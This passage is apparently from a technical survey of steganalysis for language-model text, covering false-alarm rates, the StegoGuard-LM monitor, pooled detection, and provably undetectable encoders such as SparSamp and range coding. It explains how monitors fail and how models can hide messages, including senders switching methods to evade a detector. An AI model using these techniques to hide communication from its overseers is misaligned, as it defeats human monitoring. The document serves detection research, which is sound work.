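Researchers who look for messages in images call this problem cover-source mismatch. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) lists differences in camera sensors, lenses, settings, image sizes and processing among the causes. Each affects the fine statistical patterns that a detector uses, so the detector may misclassify the noise of an unfamiliar camera as a hidden message. The survey calls changes in the payload size or the hiding method stego-mismatch.

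According to *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis* (2023), the problem is hard to avoid because researchers train detectors on standard databases but in practice can seldom tell which source a suspicious image comes from. In text, the source includes the writer, subject and platform if a person wrote it, or the model, prompt and sampling settings if a machine did. A matched test therefore removes one confound but doesn't show that the detector will work on another model.

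*Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (2019) describes three ways to reduce the mismatch. Researchers can train one detector on many sources, as Bai and colleagues later did with text. They can also train a detector for each source and choose the closest match, either for the whole test set or for each image. Choosing a detector this way works only if one of the training sources resembles the suspicious material.

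Another approach uses the suspicious material itself in training. *Unsupervised Steganalysis Based on Artificial Training Sets* (2017) describes how participants in an image steganalysis competition added test images to their training data, which is known as "training on a contaminated database". Wang and colleagues describe a similar method for text, transductive learning, which trains the detector on labelled texts from the old source and unlabelled texts from the new one. They also describe a detector by Xue and colleagues that adds an adaptation layer to a BERT-based network and combines three training objectives. In a 2024 paper, Xue and colleagues aimed to extract features that remain useful when the source changes.

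Wang and colleagues overstate their case when they write that transductive learning solves the mismatch problem. The method needs a collection of texts from the new source, which a monitor with a single suspicious message doesn't have. Adapting to a new source of human text also leaves the original confound in place, because a detector can get better at recognising GPT-2 among news articles without getting any better at recognising a payload.

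A monitor that cannot correct a mismatch may still be able to detect it. The 2019 survey suggests that a detector should then raise an alarm or refuse to classify the image. A text detector could likewise decline to classify writing unlike anything in its training data.

### What detectors of AI-written text can contribute

Some programs are openly designed to distinguish human from machine writing. DetectGPT, from 2023, makes many small changes to a text and measures how much they lower its probability under a language model. Almost any change to model-written text tends to make it less probable, while changes to human writing have a less consistent effect. Binoculars, from 2024, uses two language models to compare a text's perplexity with the level expected if a model had written it.

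Neither program needs examples of text with hidden messages, and both can provide evidence that a language model wrote a text. But if the encoder preserves the model's probabilities, they can do no better than chance at telling whether the text contains a hidden message, however well they distinguish human writing from machine writing.

An encoder that distorts the probabilities can change these scores. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a person had probably written each of their stegotexts, and the share of yes answers fell as the distortion increased. Dimgba and Williams use similar signals to look for payloads, with a detector that compares perplexities from two models. But they point out that scores that distinguish human from machine writing may not separate encoded from ordinary output of the same model.

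The value of an AI-text detector therefore depends on how much innocent text comes from machines. Suppose the detector flags 90% of machine-written texts and 5% of human ones, and the encoder preserves the model's probabilities. The last column shows how many times as often the detector flags a stegotext as an innocent text.

| Share of innocent texts that machines wrote | Share of innocent texts that the detector flags | Stegotext flags relative to innocent flags |
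|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 18 times |
| 10% | 13.5% | 6.7 times |
| 50% | 47.5% | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 81.5% | 1.1 times |
| 100% | 90% | Equal |

When people write all of the innocent texts, a flag provides 4.2 bits of evidence for a hidden message. When machines write half of them, it provides 0.9 bits. The detection rates here are invented, but better ones wouldn't change the pattern. Even a perfect AI-text detector would flag half of the innocent texts in the third row along with all of the stegotexts, so a flag would provide only 1 bit. As more people use chatbots to draft emails and posts, machine-written prose becomes weaker evidence of a hidden message.

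### When human covertexts are the right comparison

The old benchmarks are useful in settings where machine-written text is itself good reason for suspicion, such as a prison where a warden reads handwritten letters or a forum where hardly anyone uses a language model. In Cachin's terms, human writing is the cover distribution in these settings, so a detector may use any difference from it, whether that difference comes from the payload or from the model that hid it.

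Yan and colleagues call it unrealistic to judge an encoder only by how closely its output matches a language model's. For example, the encoder Discop closely matches GPT-2's output but doesn't disguise GPT-2's style, so Bai and colleagues' detector caught three quarters of its texts.

This defence has limits. A person who hides a message by swapping a few synonyms in their own letter leaves little machine prose to find. Better language models also weaken the clue. LSGC, the detector by Tang and colleagues, was far less accurate on LLsM's texts than on those of the older VAE-Stega. More natural writing is a likely reason for the drop, though the two tests also differ in other ways. Scores on GPT-2 text may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on a current model's text, even where people wrote all the innocent texts.

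A detector that only recognises machine-written prose would not help a company that monitors its own chatbot or messages between its AI agents. Every innocent text is machine-written too, so the detector would flag nearly all of them. The company can only tell whether a detector would be useful by testing it on covertexts generated with the same model, prompts and settings as the texts that carry hidden messages.

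## How often do detectors flag innocent text?

Few studies measure false alarm rates at a fixed threshold. One that does, from November 2026, found that its detector flagged 1% or 34% of clean responses, depending on the threshold. Even 1% is too many when hidden messages are rare, because false alarms then far outnumber correct detections. A monitor can reduce false alarms by combining evidence from many texts from the same source, but only if the detector's errors on those texts are largely independent.

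### One million texts

Suppose a monitor inspects a million texts, and 100 of them carry a hidden message. The detector catches half of those 100 and flags 1% of the innocent texts. It raises 50 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one flagged text in 200 carries a message. At five minutes per text, a person would need about 840 hours to check all the flagged texts.

The same detector looks good on a balanced test set. Given 1,000 stegotexts and 1,000 covertexts, it flags 500 stegotexts and 10 covertexts, for a precision of 98%. Precision is higher here because one in two texts contains a hidden message, rather than one in 10,000.

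A flag is 50 times as likely for a stegotext as for an innocent text, so it provides 5.6 bits of evidence. If one text in 10,000 is a stegotext, the monitor needs 13.3 bits just to reach even odds. Improving the detection rate barely helps, as the last column of the table shows.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Flagged texts that carry a message, if the detector catches 50% | The same, if it catches 100% |
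|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 83% | 91% |

The base-rate argument comes from research on computer break-ins. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. He then considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a system that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real.

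Axelsson also asks how many false alarms people will tolerate. He found no experiments on computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. In the table, a detector that catches half the stegotexts gets past that point only in the last row.

### What published tests report

The scores that Yan and colleagues list as standard, such as accuracy and F1, don't answer the question directly. If a paper gives both precision and the detection rate for a balanced test set, a reader can work out the false-positive rate:

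false-positive rate = detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision

If both figures are 90%, for example, the detector flags 10% of innocent texts. That rate applies only to the threshold the researchers used, so it doesn't show how many stegotexts the detector would still catch at a threshold strict enough for real monitoring.

Known false-positive rates are usually far too high for large-scale use. The 2006 synonym detector flagged 61% of unchanged sentences, and the fine-tuned Llama detectors flagged 5% to 13% of human-written sentences from film reviews. Even a 5% rate would produce 50,000 false alarms per million innocent texts.

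Very low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. If a detector flags none of n covertexts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A test with 1,000 covertexts can show only that the rate is below about 0.3%. To show that it is below 0.01%, researchers would need about 30,000 covertexts with no false alarms. Those covertexts would also have to resemble the texts the monitor will inspect, unlike the human-written sentences in most older test sets.

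### StegoGuard-LM

Dimgba and Williams report false positives at fixed thresholds for StegoGuard-LM, a system that checks a chatbot's responses and rewrites the suspicious ones. They generated 160 clean responses on ten topics with two open models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with about seven billion weights. They then tried several methods of producing versions with hidden messages. The main test used the 104 responses for which every method worked.

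Token-rank encoding writes a new response to the same prompt and hides one bit in each token. At each step, a secret key determines which bit the model's first choice stands for, and the second choice stands for the other bit. The encoder usually writes one of these two tokens. Synonym encoding instead edits the clean response and hides only one to four bits. In one 66-token answer about time management, it changed only "crucial" to "important". A third method used invisible characters, which a simple scanner always found and removed.

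The detector uses 17 features, most of them from two smaller language models that score each response:

- Ten features, five from each model, measure how probable the text is. They include its perplexity, the share of very unlikely tokens, and how much the probabilities vary between tokens and between sentences.
- Five features compare the two models' scores.
- Two features concern meaning. One estimates whether the response answers the prompt, and the other how closely it resembles a paraphrase of itself.

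A logistic regression combines the features into a probability. Dimgba and Williams trained it on nine topics at a time and tested it on the tenth. Its AUROC was 0.986 for token-rank encoding and 0.725 for synonym encoding. Most of its performance came from the ten probability features.

The stricter of the two thresholds reported in detail was set using only the training topics, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. On the test topics, the detector flagged 51 of 104 token-rank texts, 1 of 104 synonym texts and 1 of 104 clean texts. Since it flagged synonym texts as often as clean ones, a flag did not indicate whether a response contained a synonym message.

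At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector performed worse than its AUROC values suggest. If the scores of clean texts and stegotexts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.986 would correspond to a detection rate of about 78%, and 0.725 to about 7%, but the actual rates were 49% and 1%. The test is also too small to measure the false-positive rate precisely, since one flag among 104 clean texts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.02% to 5%.

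The looser threshold maximised F1 on the training topics. With it, the detector caught every token-rank text and at least 72 of the synonym texts, but also flagged 35 of the 104 clean ones. It was about twice as likely to flag a synonym text as a clean one, so a flag gave about one bit of evidence that a text was a synonym text rather than a clean one. At this rate, the detector would flag about 340,000 of a million clean responses.

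F1 favours such a loose threshold here because three quarters of the test texts carried a message, counting those with invisible characters. With that mix, a program that flagged every text would have scored 0.857, not far below the overall F1 of 0.893.

The AUROC for token-rank encoding is high partly because the encoder is crude. It writes the model's second choice about half the time, even where the first choice is almost certain. Its answer on time management contained "calenders" and "schedulING", which would make a reader suspicious without any statistics. Dimgba and Williams did not test an encoder that preserves the model's probabilities.

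### Rewriting the flagged responses

StegoGuard-LM passes each flagged response to Gemma 2, a small language model that rewords it and tries to keep the meaning. This can destroy a hidden message even if nobody reads it. The table shows how much results vary between detectors.

| Result, out of 104 | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold | Rewriting every response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-rank messages destroyed | 51 | 104 | 104 |
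| Synonym messages destroyed | 1 | 72 | 103 |
| Clean responses rewritten | 1 | 35 | 104 |

Rewriting removes nearly all messages hidden by these two encoders, but a message in an unflagged response survives because that response is never rewritten, and a better rewriting model would not change that. Adding randomness to the rewriting did not help either. When Dimgba and Williams rewrote each synonym text in three random ways, 10 of the 312 messages survived, compared with 1 of 104 under the fixed method.

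A company that rewrote every response would not need a detector, but it would alter all of its innocent text. To estimate the damage, Dimgba and Williams used an automatic similarity score, where 1 means identical, to compare responses before and after rewriting. In a later test on 48 clean responses, the system rewrote 16, with an average score of about 0.96. The score is weak evidence of whether a fact or a line of code changed. The same model rewrote and scored the responses, and no people judged the results.

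The later test also examined whether a sender could gain by switching methods. For each of the 48 responses, the sender had four attempts and learned after each attempt whether the whole message had arrived. Half the senders started with token-rank encoding and half with synonyms. Some repeated the same attempt, some tried another variant of the same method after a failure, and some switched to the other method. All faced a detector with a loose threshold.

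| Sender's policy | Bits delivered, first attempt | Bits delivered, fourth attempt | Complete messages, fourth attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 10 | 10 | 6 of 48 |
| Change variant | 10 | 12 | 7 of 48 |
| Switch method | 10 | 19 | 12 of 48 |

These results are for fixed rewriting, and random rewriting gave nearly the same ones. All of the complete messages used synonyms. The 24 senders who began with token-rank encoding failed and switched to synonyms, which the detector handled worse. Their switch accounts for most of the gain.

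The evidence that switching helps is weak. Only six of the 48 responses did better with switching than with repetition, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the study's 27 comparisons (adjusted p ≈ 0.13). Senders who switched also had few options, since 28 of the responses allowed only one synonym variant. The detector had also trained on most of the original texts in this test, so it could perform differently on new traffic.

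### Combining many texts from one source

Evidence adds up over many messages, as it does over the words of a single text. If the bell-curve assumption held for StegoGuard-LM's synonym scores and the errors were independent, averaging the scores of 20 responses from one source would raise the detection rate from 7% to about 93%, with the false-positive rate still at 1%.

Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006) introduced pooled steganalysis with the example of a criminal who spreads secret data over many of the pictures on a computer. Police who test each picture separately will get some alarms even if the owner is innocent, so they need a way to judge the whole collection.

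Ker assumed that the police have a detector that estimates how much of each image's capacity is in use. Its estimates contain random errors that average out to zero. He compared several ways to combine them:

- The police can count how many estimates are above zero. In an innocent collection, about half are. A sender can best evade this count by filling a few images completely, because a full image counts no more than one with a slightly positive estimate.
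- They can average the estimates. It then makes no difference how the sender distributes the data.
- They can use a likelihood ratio test, which asks how much better the estimates fit a mixture of innocent and altered images than innocent images alone. Against this test, a sender should spread very small payloads over all the images but concentrate larger ones in a few.

Ker tested these methods on 14,000 photographs, using a simple hiding technique that replaces the last bit of each pixel value. When photographs were tested one at a time, a detector could catch half of the altered images only by also flagging about one innocent image in 5,000, even when the altered images were filled to capacity. Averaging over many images made much smaller payloads detectable. Detection was still unreliable with ten images when the hidden data filled 1% of their total capacity, with 100 images at 0.3%,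 and with 1,000 images at 0.1%. False alarms fell very quickly as Ker added images beyond these numbers.

The pattern follows from how averages behave. The random error in an average of N estimates shrinks in proportion to √N, so a sender who wants to keep the same risk must reduce the payload per image by the same factor. The total payload is then

N × (1/√N) = √N

in relative terms. A sender with four times as many images can safely hide only twice as much data. This assumes that the detector rarely makes extreme errors, because a few wild estimates make an average settle more slowly.

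Ker's rule describes a sender who knows little about the monitor's detector. In later work on images, senders use their own detector to decide where to put the data. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, report that when the sender's and monitor's detectors differ, the safe payload is smaller and grows more slowly with the number of images, whichever side has the better detector.

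### Finding Twitter accounts that hide messages

Wilson and colleagues applied pooling to text in 2015. They collected 72 million tweets from 1.2 million users and selected 1,000 users who had each written between 1,000 and 2,000 tweets. They hid messages in these users' tweets with T-Lex and with their own paraphrasing system, CoverTweet. An automatic version of CoverTweet, which picked the most probable paraphrase, produced a million stegotexts. A person chose the most fluent paraphrase for a smaller set of ten users with 100 tweets each at every payload.

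For each tweet, the detector calculated 203 features, such as word counts, word lengths, sentence probabilities, and how many phrases appeared in CoverTweet's paraphrase database. To judge a batch of tweets by one user, it took the minimum, maximum, mean and variance of each feature across the batch. A small, consistent change shows up in the mean, and an occasional odd phrase shows up in the minimum or maximum. The researchers trained the detector on some users and tested it on others.

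| Hiding method, one bit per tweet | Tweets judged together | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CoverTweet with a person choosing | 1 | 0.509 |
| Automatic CoverTweet | 1 | 0.551 |
| T-Lex | 1 | 0.667 |
| Automatic CoverTweet | 100 | 0.963 |

Single tweets are hard to classify partly because many stegotexts were identical to the originals. CoverTweet left a tweet unchanged if it already encoded the right bit, which should happen about half the time. Even a detector that spotted every change could then reach an AUROC of only 0.75. With 100 tweets, a detector has about 50 changed ones to find.

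Knowing the sender's method made detection more accurate. For batches of ten tweets with two hidden bits each, the error rate was 31% with sentence probabilities alone, 22% with features based on CoverTweet's database, and 17% with everything combined.

The human-assisted version was harder to detect. With four bits per tweet and batches of 100, the error rate was 21%, although people had been unable to tell such tweets from ordinary ones. The detector clearly succeeded, but that error rate is still too high for a censor. The study reports error rates and curves but not false positives at a fixed threshold. If the error rate were the same for guilty and innocent users, a censor who screened all 1.2 million accounts would wrongly flag about 250,000.

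The test also gave the monitor an advantage, because every tweet in a guilty batch carried a payload. A real sender could mix a few stegotexts with many ordinary tweets.

### Correlated errors

Pooling results across an account's texts can make false accusations rare, but it can miss accounts that hide messages in only a few texts. Suppose a monitor uses the detector that catches 50% of stegotexts and flags 1% of innocent texts. The monitor checks 20 texts from each account and accuses the account only if the detector flags at least five. If the errors are independent, this catches 99.4% of accounts that hide a message in every text, and wrongly accuses about one innocent account in 700,000. An account that hides messages in only two of its texts almost never reaches five flags.

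Now suppose the false alarms are spread unevenly. The detector flags 40% of the texts by an unusual 2% of writers, perhaps because they write in a second language or use many legal terms, and only 0.2% of the texts by everyone else. The average false-positive rate is still 1%, so an ordinary test would show no difference. But about 95% of the unusual writers reach five flags, so the monitor wrongly accuses 1.9% of all innocent accounts, or 19,000 in a million instead of one or two. Collecting more texts makes this worse, because the detector then wrongly accuses those writers more consistently.

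Ker found the same problem in images. On his 14,000 photographs, the detector's estimates were almost unbiased, too high by only 0.02% of capacity. On other kinds of image, such as colour pictures that had never been compressed, the estimates were commonly off by 0.5% or more. That hardly matters for one image, but a pooled detector can't distinguish a constant error of 0.5% from a sender who fills 0.5% of every image, so it produces many false positives on large collections.

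A monitor can correct the error by training on innocent material of the same kind. When none is available, Ker suggests either subtracting the largest plausible error, which makes small payloads undetectable, or looking for a few files that stand out from the rest of the collection. The second approach misses a sender who spreads the data evenly across the files.

For text, the best reference would be earlier writing by the same person, or ordinary output from the same model and prompt. Pooling helps most when a monitor has such a reference, knows which texts come from the same source, and faces a sender who hides messages often. Larger batches do not help if the detector picks up the wrong signal. When Wilson and colleagues trained their detector on automatic CoverTweet texts and tested it on human-assisted ones, accuracy fell as the batches grew. They left the cause for later work, but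 a consistent difference between the two kinds of text could explain the drop.

### Chance matches

A monitor could also look for the message itself by trying many possible decoding rules. With enough rules, some innocent texts will appear to contain a readable phrase, even though such a phrase seems like much better evidence than a high score.

Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* when they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash to hide short phrases in ordinary answers. In one version of the task, they told the models to convert the phrase to binary but not how to put the digits into the text. In some answers, the researchers found the digits in the word lengths, with an even number of letters standing for 0 and an odd number for 1. For example, eight words with 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters give 01110011, the standard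 computer code for "s".

They wrote six extra decoding procedures for patterns like this and ran them on the 7,200 answers. Each procedure tries several readings. The one for word lengths, for example, swaps the roles of 0 and 1, starts at each of eight positions, and splits hyphenated words in two ways. The procedures found the assigned phrase in 706 answers where the original checks had not.

Because the researchers had designed these procedures after looking at the answers, they needed to rule out coincidence. They paired 1,500 of the answers with unrelated phrases from the same experiment, ran the search again, and found no matches. That makes chance an unlikely explanation for the 706, though it doesn't prove that the models chose these patterns deliberately. Zero matches in 1,500 attempts is also consistent with a false-match rate of up to 0.2%, or 2,000 in a million texts.

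More importantly, the program in this control knew which phrase to look for, and a monitor usually doesn't. Suppose word lengths in a 100-word text are odd or even at random. A three-letter word takes 24 bits, so it can start at 77 positions, and swapping 0 and 1 doubles that to 154 readings. The chance of finding one particular word is

154 / 2²⁴ ≈ 1 in 109,000

A monitor who accepts any of 1,000 three-letter words finds one in about 0.9% of innocent texts. With ten independent rules of this kind, the share rises to almost 9%. Longer messages are much more reliable evidence. One answer by Gemini contained the hidden message "serene lakes", which takes 96 bits and would appear by accident with a probability of about one in 10²⁸.

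A monitor searching for unknown messages needs to run every rule on a large collection of innocent texts as a control, and count how often something readable appears. The monitor also has to set the minimum message length and the list of rules beforehand, because someone who keeps adding rules will almost certainly find a match, even in innocent text. This search works only on unencrypted messages, since an encrypted one looks random even under the correct rule.

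## Can a message be hidden without any statistical trace?

A message can be hidden without any statistical trace if the innocent texts are a language model's own output. Several encoders published since 2023 leave every token exactly as likely as in ordinary sampling, so a monitor who has only the text can do no better than guess. But this has been proven only for ideal encoders. Real programs round numbers, misidentify where tokens begin, and sometimes end the text as soon as the message is complete, and some of these flaws leave a trace.

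### How divergence limits a detector

Cachin, who first presented his theory in 1998, calls an encoder ε-secure if the KL divergence between covertexts and stegotexts is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. The divergence restricts both of a detector's error rates at once. A verdict of "flagged" or "not flagged" is a very short summary of a text, and summarising can't increase the divergence. If f is the false-positive rate and q the detection rate, then

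f · log₂(f/q) + (1 − f) · log₂((1 − f)/(1 − q)) ≤ D(C ‖ S)

For a monitor who accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, this gives the following limits:

| Divergence of the whole text | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 53% |
| 0.1 bits | 10% |
| 0.01 bits | 2.7% |
| 0 | 1% |

If the distributions of stegotexts and innocent texts differ by 0.1 bits, even the best possible detector misses nine out of ten stegotexts. If the difference is zero, every possible text is as likely with a hidden message as without one, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and any detector flags stegotexts exactly as often as innocent texts. Pooling a thousand texts doesn't help, because each adds zero bits of evidence.

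### Monitors with limited computing time

In practice, the sender and receiver share a short key, perhaps 128 bits long, and a pseudorandom generator stretches it into a long stream of random-looking numbers. This can't give perfect security for every message, because a monitor who knew the message and had unlimited time could try every key and see whether one of them extracts it.

Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn gave a more practical definition in 2002. As Yan and Murawaki state it, an encoder is secure if the rates at which any efficient detector flags stegotexts and covertexts differ by at most a negligible amount. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, and a difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than any such power grows. The definition covers chosen hiddentext attacks, in which the monitor picks the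 hidden message.

For a 128-bit key, the difference between the two definitions hardly matters. A monitor who tried a trillion keys per second for a billion years would test about one in ten billion of the possible keys.

Proofs of this kind usually compare several versions of the encoder. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* uses a simple one. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) describes an encoder that draws a numbered list of samples from the model, one for each possible message, and writes the sample whose number matches the actual message. The proof then has two steps:

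- Replace the key's pseudorandom numbers with truly random ones. A detector that noticed the change could also tell the generator's output from true randomness, which a good generator makes infeasible.
- Leave out the message and take any sample from the list. Since each sample is an ordinary draw from the model, it makes no difference to the text which one the encoder writes.

The encoder's output is therefore as hard to distinguish from ordinary text as the generator's numbers are from random ones. *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) proves a similar result for hiding any payload in a language model's response. Only someone with the key can detect or extract the payload.

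### Replacing the sampler's random numbers

Ordinary sampling also uses random numbers. In the arithmetic coding example, token A covers the line from 0 to 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.8, C from 0.8 to 0.95 and D from 0.95 to 1. A program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes the token whose interval contains it. An encrypted message looks like random digits, so an encoder can use it to supply that number.

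Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *SparSamp*, do this by shifting a shared random number. Suppose the key gives 0.62 and the message has three bits. The encoder adds one eighth for 001, two eighths for 010, and so on, and starts again from 0 when it passes 1:

| Message | Number after the shift | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.620 | B |
| 001 | 0.745 | B |
| 010 | 0.870 | C |
| 011 | 0.995 | D |
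| 100 | 0.120 | A |
| 101 | 0.245 | A |
| 110 | 0.370 | A |
| 111 | 0.495 | A |

To send 110, the encoder writes A. The receiver has the same key, so it can reconstruct the table and narrow the message to four possibilities. For the next token, the encoder spreads only these four along the line, a quarter apart. If the next shared number is 0.10 and the probabilities stay the same, 100 and 101 lead to A, 110 leads to B and 111 leads to C. The encoder writes B, and the receiver knows the message is 110.

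A monitor without the key can't determine the starting numbers, 0.62 and 0.10. They were equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, and so are the numbers produced by any shift. D therefore appears 5% of the time whatever the message is, just as in ordinary sampling.

Yan and Murawaki's range coding combines this idea with the shrinking intervals of arithmetic coding. The message 110 is the number 6 on a line from 0 to 8. The encoder rotates it by 0.62 of the line's length, which gives 6 + 4.96 = 10.96, or 2.96 after wrapping around. This falls in A's half, from 0 to 4, so the encoder writes A and continues within that half. The encoder then rotates the number by 0.10 of the new length, to 3.36. C now covers 3.2 to 3.8, so the encoder writes C.

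The receiver takes the middle of C's interval, 3.5, and reverses both rotations. The result is 6.14, which rounds to 6, the original message.

The rotation removes a distortion that occurs near the end of a message. Without it, only whole numbers can occur, so once the interval runs from 0 to 4, the only possible values are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Because 0 and 1 lead to A, and 2 and 3 lead to B, C and D can never appear. A random rotation makes every position in the interval possible, which restores the correct probabilities.

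### Meteor, couplings and distribution copies

Three earlier encoders achieved similar results with other methods. Meteor, from 2021, encrypts the next part of the message with fresh bits from the key, treats the result as a binary fraction, and writes the token whose interval contains that fraction. The receiver knows only the interval, so it can recover only the leading digits shared by all numbers in it, if there are any. Numbers in A's interval begin with 0, in B's with 1, in C's with 11 and in D's with 1111. The tokens therefore carry one, one, two and four bits, or 1.3 bits on average. Before choosing the next token, the encoder re-encrypts any bits the receiver couldn't recover.

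That is less than this distribution's entropy of 1.65 bits, the most that an exact encoder can hide per token on average. Meteor loses the difference because it treats each token separately.

The minimum-entropy coupling method of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, iMEC (2023), starts from a table of probabilities. Each row is a message and each column a token. The rows must add up to the probabilities of the messages and the columns to those of the model. For two encrypted bits, one such table is:

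| Message | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 01 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 |

For the message 11, the encoder writes B with probability 20%, C with 60% and D with 20%. The overall frequencies, shown in the bottom row, don't change. After each token, the receiver updates the probabilities of the messages, and the encoder builds a new table. Many tables have the right totals, and the receiver learns the most about the message from the one with the lowest entropy. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also proved the converse, that every perfectly secure method amounts to a table of this kind.

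Discop, also from 2023, makes several copies of the line, each rotated by a different amount, and uses the message to choose a copy. With a shared number of 0.62 and two copies half a turn apart, a message bit of 0 gives token B and a 1 gives token A. Four copies would give B, C, A and A, so the receiver couldn't tell the last two copies apart, and the encoder would have to hide fewer bits in that token. These collisions are most common when one token is much more likely than the others.

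### Which methods are exact?

Yan and Murawaki compared these encoders by hiding 128-bit messages with GPT-2, using its full vocabulary. Where they tested two versions of a method, the table shows the one that hides more bits per token, which is also slower. The last column is a limit that follows from their results by Pinsker's inequality, under which the total variation distance is at most √(0.347 × D), where D is the divergence of the whole text in bits.

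| Method | Divergence per token (bits) | Bits hidden per token | Share of the entropy used | Highest possible accuracy on one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor, sorted | 0.041 | 4.77 | 82% | 81% |
| Arithmetic coding | 0.002 | 5.86 | 99.8% | 56% |
| Adaptive grouping | 0.00016 | 4.81 | 82% | 52% |
| iMEC | 0 | 4.16 | 71% | 50% |
| Discop, sorted | 0 | 5.58 | 95% | 50% |
| SparSamp | 0 | 5.74 | 97% | 50% |
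| Range coding with rotation | 0 | 5.93 | 100% | 50% |

The first three methods preserve the model's probabilities only approximately. Meteor truncates them to a limited number of binary digits. Adaptive grouping would be exact if the tokens could be divided into groups of equal probability, but this is almost never possible. The zeros for the other four methods come from mathematical proofs, since no experiment could show a divergence of exactly zero.

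The figures for the inexact methods depend on the implementation as well as the method. For arithmetic coding, Ziegler and colleagues measured a divergence about 30,000 times smaller than the one in the table.

"Provably secure" therefore doesn't always mean exact. In *Breaking the Generative Steganography Trilemma*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) rate Meteor's security as optimal because their standard allows a small divergence. They don't give arithmetic coding that rating, even though its divergence was much smaller than Meteor's in Yan and Murawaki's test. They also present an exact method, ANStega, which runs a modern compression algorithm in reverse and combines each step with fresh numbers from the key.

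Exact methods used to be slow. In the GPT-2 test, iMEC hid 27 bits per second and Discop hid 44, while the newer SparSamp hid 1,268 and range coding hid 1,555. Range coding can hide a 128-bit message in less than a tenth of a second, so senders no longer have much reason to choose an inexact method for its speed.

### What the proofs assume

All of these proofs compare a stegotext with ordinary output from the same model. For example, *Alkaid* (2026), an encoder designed to survive small edits to the text, provably produces output that is computationally indistinguishable from the model's random sampling. Its default setting leaves out the least likely 5% of tokens, so the proof holds only if the innocent texts come from a program with the same cut-off. These proofs don't apply when people wrote the innocent texts, which is why a detector could tell Discop's texts from human film reviews.

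The sender and receiver must also share a secret key. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) points out that Meteor, Discop and SparSamp all use the seed of a random number generator as this key. In its experiments, keeping the prompt secret as well did little to protect the seed when the model used its full vocabulary. The monitor can therefore know the model, the prompt and the method, as long as the key remains secret. The encoder must use new numbers from the key each time, because restarting from the same point would produce the same text whenever the message and prompt were repeated.

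Another condition is that the model has more than one likely next token. Yan and Murawaki give the example of a sentence about contaminated water that ends in "Escherichia", where GPT-style models give "coli" a probability of 99.5%. A Huffman code would write "coli" only half the time and leave an obvious trace. An exact encoder almost always writes it, but the entropy is only 0.05 bits, so a text made up of such tokens would need about 2,400 of them to carry 128 bits.

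Entropy was lower in the larger models tested. It averaged about 5.9 bits per token for GPT-2, 4.6 for OPT-1.3b and 3.5 for Llama 2, so a 128-bit message took about 22, 27 and 36 tokens respectively. A model set to always write its most likely token can't carry a message this way.

Finally, the arithmetic must be exact, or precise enough that no monitor could collect enough text to detect the errors. The next section covers whether a language model acting alone could meet these conditions.

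### Rounding errors

Arithmetic coding with 16-bit numbers divides the line from 0 to 1 into 65,536 steps. A token whose probability is much smaller than one step may get no interval, so the encoder can never write it. Each of these tokens is extremely rare, but a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so some of the rare ones will appear in a large collection of ordinary text.

Cao, Wang and Hu (2026) turned this into a test in *Breaking the "Provable Security"*. *STEALTH* (2026), which presents an encoder meant to work across different hardware, describes the test and applies it to several methods. The monitor uses the sender's model to calculate the probability of every token, counts the tokens below a very low threshold, and compares that count with the number expected from ordinary sampling.

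Ordinary sampling should produce about 74 tokens with probabilities below 2⁻²⁴ (about one in 17 million) in *STEALTH*'s collection. If these events are independent, the chance of finding none is about 1 in 10³². The test detected arithmetic coding with 12-bit and 16-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers, the result was borderline, at about two standard deviations, and it showed too many rare tokens, whereas the test was designed to find missing ones.

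A second test checks the whole range of probabilities. For every token, the monitor picks a random point in that token's interval on the line. For a B in the toy example, the point falls between 0.5 and 0.8. If the text comes from ordinary sampling, the points are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An encoder that writes D too often produces too many points above 0.95. This test also detected 12-bit arithmetic coding with every model family in the experiment.

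Cao and colleagues' test also flagged an ordinary sampler that hid no message, because of a flaw in the sampler's 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Missing rare tokens are therefore evidence of steganography only if the software that writes the innocent texts doesn't have the same flaw, which a monitor needs to check first.

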